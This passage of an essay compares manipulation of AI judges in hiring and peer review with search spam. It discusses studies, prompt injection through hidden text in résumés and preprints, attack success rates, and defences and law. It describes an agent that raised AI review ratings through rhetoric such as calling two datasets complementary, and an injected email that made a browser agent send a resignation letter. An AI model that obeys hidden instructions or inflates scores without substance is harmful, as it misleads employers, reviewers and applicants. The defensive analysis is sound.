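Better prose contributed little to the gains. Overall, 31% of the agent's revisions became the new best version, compared with 49% of those that changed how the paper positioned itself among earlier work and 28% of those that polished sentences. It was also easier to raise the reviewers' opinion of the paper's strengths than to soften their criticism of its weaknesses. They saw greater strengths after 86% of the revisions, but judged the weaknesses more harshly after 32%.

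In one case, a reviewer had complained that a paper used only two datasets. The agent described the two as complementary, and the next review listed this as a strength. The rating rose from 3 to 6, although the paper still used the same two datasets. But ratings for papers with serious gaps in their experiments levelled off at about 5.0 to 5.5.

Yang and colleagues argue that a reviewer's rating should not rise systematically when the science stays the same. This standard resembles the strict definition of web spam and is open to the same objection, since a discussion that explains what the results mean can make a paper more useful even when the science is unchanged. A revision that calls two datasets complementary is harder to defend. The researchers did not show the revised papers to human reviewers, who might have been swayed by some of the same changes.

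Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, studied a narrower kind of persuasion on newer models. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 submissions to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted and half rejected, each once in a confident style and once in a style hedged with words such as "may" and "appears". Six models then reviewed both versions. The researchers counted a rating above 4.5 as acceptance.

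| AI reviewer | Confident version rated higher | Hedged version rated higher | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0% |

The baseline problem also appears in the last row. Gemma 3 preferred the confident version about six times as often as the hedged one, but this almost never changed a decision because its average rating was about 7. Gemini 3.5 Flash's repeated ratings of an unchanged paper had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, compared with about 0.5 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so many of its reversals in either direction were probably due to chance.

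The results of Macharla Vasu and colleagues are better evidence that AI reviewers penalize hedging than that they reward confident rhetoric, which is the conclusion the researchers draw. The original papers had 1.5 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6. All six models rated the hedged versions significantly lower than the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions significantly higher. Unusually cautious writing could therefore lower a paper's ratings a lot, but an author who already writes like most others would gain little by sounding more confident.

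It is also debatable whether the hedged versions made the same claims. The researchers instructed Claude to preserve the scientific meaning, and automatic checks suggested that it mostly did. But "may improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "improves accuracy", and a human reviewer might reasonably rate the hedged paper lower too. None of the studies described here tested whether human reviewers did so on the same papers.

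Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment with preliminary evidence that people rate identical research somewhat lower when the abstract sounds non-native. The six AI reviewers showed no significant preference between native-like and non-native-like English versions of whole papers. When the researchers told three of the models to give weight to style, all three clearly preferred the native-like versions, so the test could have detected a strong bias. AI reviewers may be less biased than people against non-native-like English, although the two experiments used different texts and methods.

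AI reviewers also complain less than human reviewers about unclear writing. In Zhu and colleagues' study, clarity of presentation accounted for 24% of the weaknesses listed by human reviewers but only 5% of those listed by GPT-5-mini. Li and colleagues found a gap in the same direction for nearly all of their 12 models. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) likewise reports a highly significant difference between human-written and AI-written ICLR reviews in their criticism of presentation. If conferences come to rely on AI reviewers, authors will have less reason to write clearly for human readers.

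## Where an AI judge differs from a search engine

A language model may follow instructions written on the page it is judging, whereas a word-counting formula treats them like any other text. This difference is the most obvious reason to doubt that the history of search spam is a good guide to AI judges.

### Instructions and data

David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a database attack that dates from the 1990s. In one of his examples of prompt injection, a CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the applicant. In SQL injection, the attacker types a database command into an ordinary field on a website, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which mark the user's text as data so the database never runs it as a command. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare. David C doubts that anyone will find an equivalent fix for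 language models.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) supports this doubt. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, using the same conversion for the operator's instructions and the text it is judging. The paper proves that such a model cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection unless something else enforces the separation. Ordinary computers also keep programs and data in one memory and need outside enforcement to tell them apart, so the proof leaves room for models with a different design. It also doesn't show how hard it is to find an injected instruction that works, which matters more to an employer than whether one exists.

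OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the software security foundation OWASP ranked prompt injection as the greatest risk in language-model applications for the third year running. It would not have made OWASP's top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says few successful injections become public because companies work hard to stop them. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if security specialists were overrating the risk.

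Some models have become much harder to manipulate. The Decoder reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios where the model operated a web browser. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. However, if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about 5% of the time.

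Results on one test may not carry over to another. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, had become worse at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic quietly reported this under a reassuring headline. Yet Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on the Gray Swan test, at 2.6%.

All these tests also concern agents, and an AI judge is harder to protect in one respect. If an agent that is supposed to summarise emails sends one to a stranger instead, software can block the action or ask the user to confirm it. If a judge obeys a hidden prompt and gives a high score, software can't catch it in the same way, because a high score is a normal output for a judge.

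David C recommends that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Applicants have no right to score their own applications, so if the rule were applied strictly, a model that has read a résumé could only advise on it, not decide anything about it.

An employer can at least limit the damage by having the model assess each résumé separately, so that a hidden prompt can raise one applicant's score but cannot lower anyone else's. If the model compares ten résumés in one prompt, an instruction in one of them can affect all ten.

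A defender of the search precedent could reply that search engines never fully cured spam either. SQL injection became rare because programmers could remove its cause, whereas Google has had to keep detecting spam and making it less profitable. On this view, having a weakness that can't be cured makes AI judges more like search engines.

Separating instructions from data would not end manipulation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that misleading data can still steer an agent that ignores every outside instruction. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering (manipulating people through deception) more than simple commands. For example, an applicant can mislead the model by lying convincingly about their experience, without giving it any instructions.

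This reply is mostly right about the kind of contest to expect, but it leaves out how much a single change can achieve. Each repetition of "apple" raised a page's search score by less than the one before, while one successful instruction to an AI judge can move the worst résumé in the pile to the top.

### Evidence from outside the document

Search engines could check a page's claims about itself against links from other sites, but an AI judge often has only the document that the evaluated party wrote. Outside evidence is available in hiring and peer review, where an employer can call a former manager and a reviewer can run a paper's code, but the number of documents makes it difficult to gather for each one.

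In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022 and found that each position attracted 2,404 applications on average. If a reference call takes 20 minutes, calling one referee for every applicant would take about 800 hours, compared with a little over three hours for ten finalists. Employers can therefore realistically check references only after a quicker method has removed most of the applicants, and hidden text is meant to manipulate that quicker method.

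If a person needed an hour to run the code for each of ICML's roughly 25,000 submissions, running it all would take more than 12 years of full-time work. Running the code would show whether it produces the reported numbers, though not whether the experiment was well designed. A replication with new data would be better evidence, but it could cost as much as the original study. An AI agent could run the code more cheaply, but it would have to process the authors' files, which can also contain instructions to the agent.

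Employers could also collect kinds of evidence that applicants can't produce just by writing. All the employers that Bommasani and colleagues studied used pymetrics, a company that had applicants play 12 or 16 short online games measuring traits such as processing speed, planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The classifier gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and recommended those above 0.5.

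White text cannot change the result of a game. Applicants could practise or ask a friend to play, but both take more effort than adding a line to a file. It is harder to tell whether the games measure anything an employer should care about. Bommasani and colleagues did not test this, and they cite researchers who doubt that such scores predict success in a job.

The contrast with search is also weaker than it looks, because an operator can choose to show a judge more than one document. A conference can compare thousands of submissions, and a screening company can compare applications across all its clients. The 18 preprints that Lin found contained only six different hidden texts, so a program that looked for the same unusual passage in several files would have caught most of them, much as repeated phrases exposed the German spammer. But comparison cannot show whether an applicant worked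 at a particular bank, so an employer needs a referee for facts of that kind.

### Practising in private

A web spammer has to publish a page, wait for the crawler, and guess which secret signal changed its ranking. But a job applicant can ask a commercial chatbot to score a résumé, revise it, and try again within a minute, and the employer sees only the final version.

Repeating an attack can make it much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had risen to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

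If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of succeeding, eight attempts would have reached 79%. The attackers needed about 200, which suggests that some situations were much harder than others, and that an attacker who had failed several times was probably facing one of the harder ones.

OpenAI rehearses attacks in its own security work. It trained a language model to look for prompt injections that work on its browser agent, and the model can test each idea on a simulated agent before committing to it. In one demonstration, a malicious email made the agent send the user's boss a resignation letter, although the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. The agent that rewrote preprints for Yang and colleagues is a closer parallel to paper review. It used each AI review to improve the next version, and usually obtained a higher rating.

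That agent practised on the same reviewer that gave the final rating. A job applicant, by contrast, usually does not know which model an employer uses, what criteria it received, or whether it reads the file's text or an image of the page. The evidence that manipulation transfers from one model to another is mixed at best. Collu and colleagues had to tailor their hidden prompts to some models, and the instruction that controlled GPT-4o-mini's ratings of NeurIPS papers had little effect on GPT-5.4.

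Applicants can guess the system more easily when many employers use the same one. Bommasani and colleagues cite a May 2023 figure that more than 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue. At pymetrics, which scored applicants on games, 42 models each screened applicants for more than one company. The models were deterministic, so an applicant with the same game results always received the same score. If a text-based system were also deterministic, hidden text that raised a résumé's score at one employer would raise it at every employer that used the same model and criteria. The pymetrics records cannot show how often this happens, because they cover games and not text.

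Web spammers also ran experiments, and they ran them on the real search engine. They could publish thousands of pages and see exactly where each one ranked. Job applicants have more attempts but worse information, because they practise on a substitute for the employer's AI judge and employers seldom tell them their scores.

Logging failed attempts, a common defence, is less useful when attackers can practise privately. David C advises companies to log them because attackers probably have to refine their methods on the live system, but an applicant who practises at home leaves no failures in the employer's logs.

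An employer could respond by choosing one of three models at random after applications close, and using it for everyone who applied for that job. A hidden prompt that works on only one of the three would then succeed a third of the time. The employer would have to check that all three models give sensible scores, and the method wouldn't help against a prompt that works on all of them.

Developers also have an advantage over outsiders who practise attacks on their own. OpenAI's automated attacker can read the target model's internal reasoning, which the company does not show to users.

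### Separate employers and shared penalties

Google can remove a site from most people's search results with one decision. An employer who catches an applicant using hidden text can reject only that application, and the applicant can send the same file to another employer. Journals also act separately from one another, although some conferences, such as ICML, may share offenders' names.

A screening company with many clients could recognise a hidden prompt from an earlier application and warn its other clients, much as Google's treatment of a site covers every query. The search precedent would then apply quite well, with the company in Google's position.

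The same arrangement would spread mistakes. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) discusses "algorithmic blackballing", Ajunwa's term for cases where every firm uses an algorithm that rejects the same person. In one example, an applicant learned that all the firms he had applied to used the same algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition and marked him down for it. The paper considers an argument that people in this position could reasonably reject the whole system if a cheap alternative would reduce the number of people excluded everywhere, rather than just change who they are.

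Bommasani and colleagues measured this kind of exclusion. Of the people who applied to ten pymetrics positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would explain. Applicants would need to submit 25 applications to get the rate of complete rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. In a simulation, every applicant received a recommendation from at least one pymetrics model, so the rejected applicants were not simply unemployable. These figures concern ordinary rejections, but a false accusation that a vendor shared with its clients could follow an applicant in the same way.

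Even a good detector would produce many false accusations at this scale. If it had the same false-positive rate as Murray's PhantomLint had on ICML papers, it would flag about 3,900 honest applications among the 4.2 million in the pymetrics data. Résumés have more varied layouts than conference papers, so the real rate could well be higher.

Being caught also harms an individual more than it harms most websites, because an applicant cannot replace their name and employment history as a counterfeiter can replace a lost domain for a few dollars. This makes $L$, the expected loss, much larger in the earlier calculation of when cheating is worthwhile. A small chance of being caught might therefore deter an applicant but not a counterfeit shop, even if employers never exchange information. Someone the software accuses by mistake suffers the same large loss, which is a good reason to have a person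 look at the file first.

### The law on automated hiring

American courts have treated Google's rankings as protected opinions, which gives the company wide freedom to demote sites, but employers have less freedom to reject job applicants.

The European Union's AI Act classes CV-sorting software as high-risk. Its duties for such systems, including human oversight, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor could therefore keep private employers' current screening software outside these rules by leaving its design largely unchanged.

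Cuatrecasas' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation still prohibits fully automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applies. An employer whose software rejects everyone with hidden text in their résumé, without any human involvement, would seem to need one of those exceptions.

Under draft European Commission guidelines, a high-risk system doesn't lose that classification just because a person is involved, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. The law firm Ropes & Gray considers two questions critical: whether the tool materially shapes the decision and whether the human oversight is genuine. A recruiter who approves a list of rejections without opening any files would probably not be providing genuine oversight.

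Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). Wrongly accused applicants could use this right to learn that software had flagged their files, which employers now seldom tell them. It is less clear whether they can do so before December 2027. The EU did not postpone Article 86, but the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU did postpone the rules that define those systems.

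Under the "four-fifths rule" in American discrimination law, a hiring process may attract scrutiny if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all applications, the pymetrics software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But under federal guidelines the rule applies to each job separately, and when Bommasani and colleagues applied it that way, 10.6% of positions fell below the standard for Black applicants.

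The four-fifths rule offers little protection against false accusations of cheating. Murray's detector made some of its errors on unusual letters, so a similar tool might wrongly flag people whose names contain them. If it rejected 1% of qualified applicants in one group and none in another, and the groups were otherwise treated alike, the ratio of their selection rates would be 0.99. This is above the rule's threshold of 0.8, so the rule would not reveal the problem. Some local laws, such as New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, deal specifically with hiring software.

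### What an AI judge can do better

An AI judge can use the meaning of a document. An engine that counted matching words could rank the page "Bill Clinton Sucks" highly, whereas a language model can recognise that the page contains no useful information. Keyword stuffing failed on every AI search system that Chen and colleagues tested, though perhaps not because the models understood the text. Google also uses machine learning to recognise spam, so an AI judge has less of an advantage over a modern search engine than over AltaVista. A judge that responds to meaning can also be persuaded, as the rewritten preprints showed.

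A model can also give reasons for a score, but they may not be what caused it. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, for example in hiring. A model that has followed a hidden prompt can write a fluent justification for the high score it was told to give.

Reasons are still useful if someone can check them. An employer could require the model to quote the passage that shows each qualification, then use a program to confirm that the passage appears on the visible page. If the model gives an applicant full marks for payroll experience but cannot quote a line about payroll, a recruiter knows to check that score. This would expose many unsupported scores, but it would not catch an applicant who had invented the experience.

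An AI judge's clearest advantage is that people can check its results before anyone acts on them. Google has to answer a query immediately, so it cannot have a person inspect the top ten pages first. An employer may have days or weeks to choose whom to interview. The pymetrics software recommended 58% of applicants for a position on average, about 1,400 people for a typical job, and a recruiter could not read that many applications carefully. But if the judge ranks applicants and the employer wants to interview ten, a recruiter could read the top 30 résumés in two and a half hours, at five minutes each.

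Hidden prompts work by moving résumés to the top, so this check would cover the applicants who gained most from them. At Duke University's rate of about 1%, roughly 24 of 2,404 applicants would have hidden prompts in their files. Even if all 24 reached the top 30, the recruiter could discard the plainly unqualified ones and read the next 24 in another two hours. A qualified applicant with a hidden prompt might still get through unless the recruiter also saw the extracted text.

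The check works only if the recruiter is willing to disagree with the software. In a European Commission example, a public employment agency uses a system to rank candidates for vacancies, and caseworkers may rely heavily on it to manage large volumes of applications. The Commission treats the system as high-risk with no exception, even though a person handles each case. Caseworkers with hundreds of files have little time to question the ranking, and they may never open the file of an honest applicant whom someone else's hidden prompt has pushed down the list.
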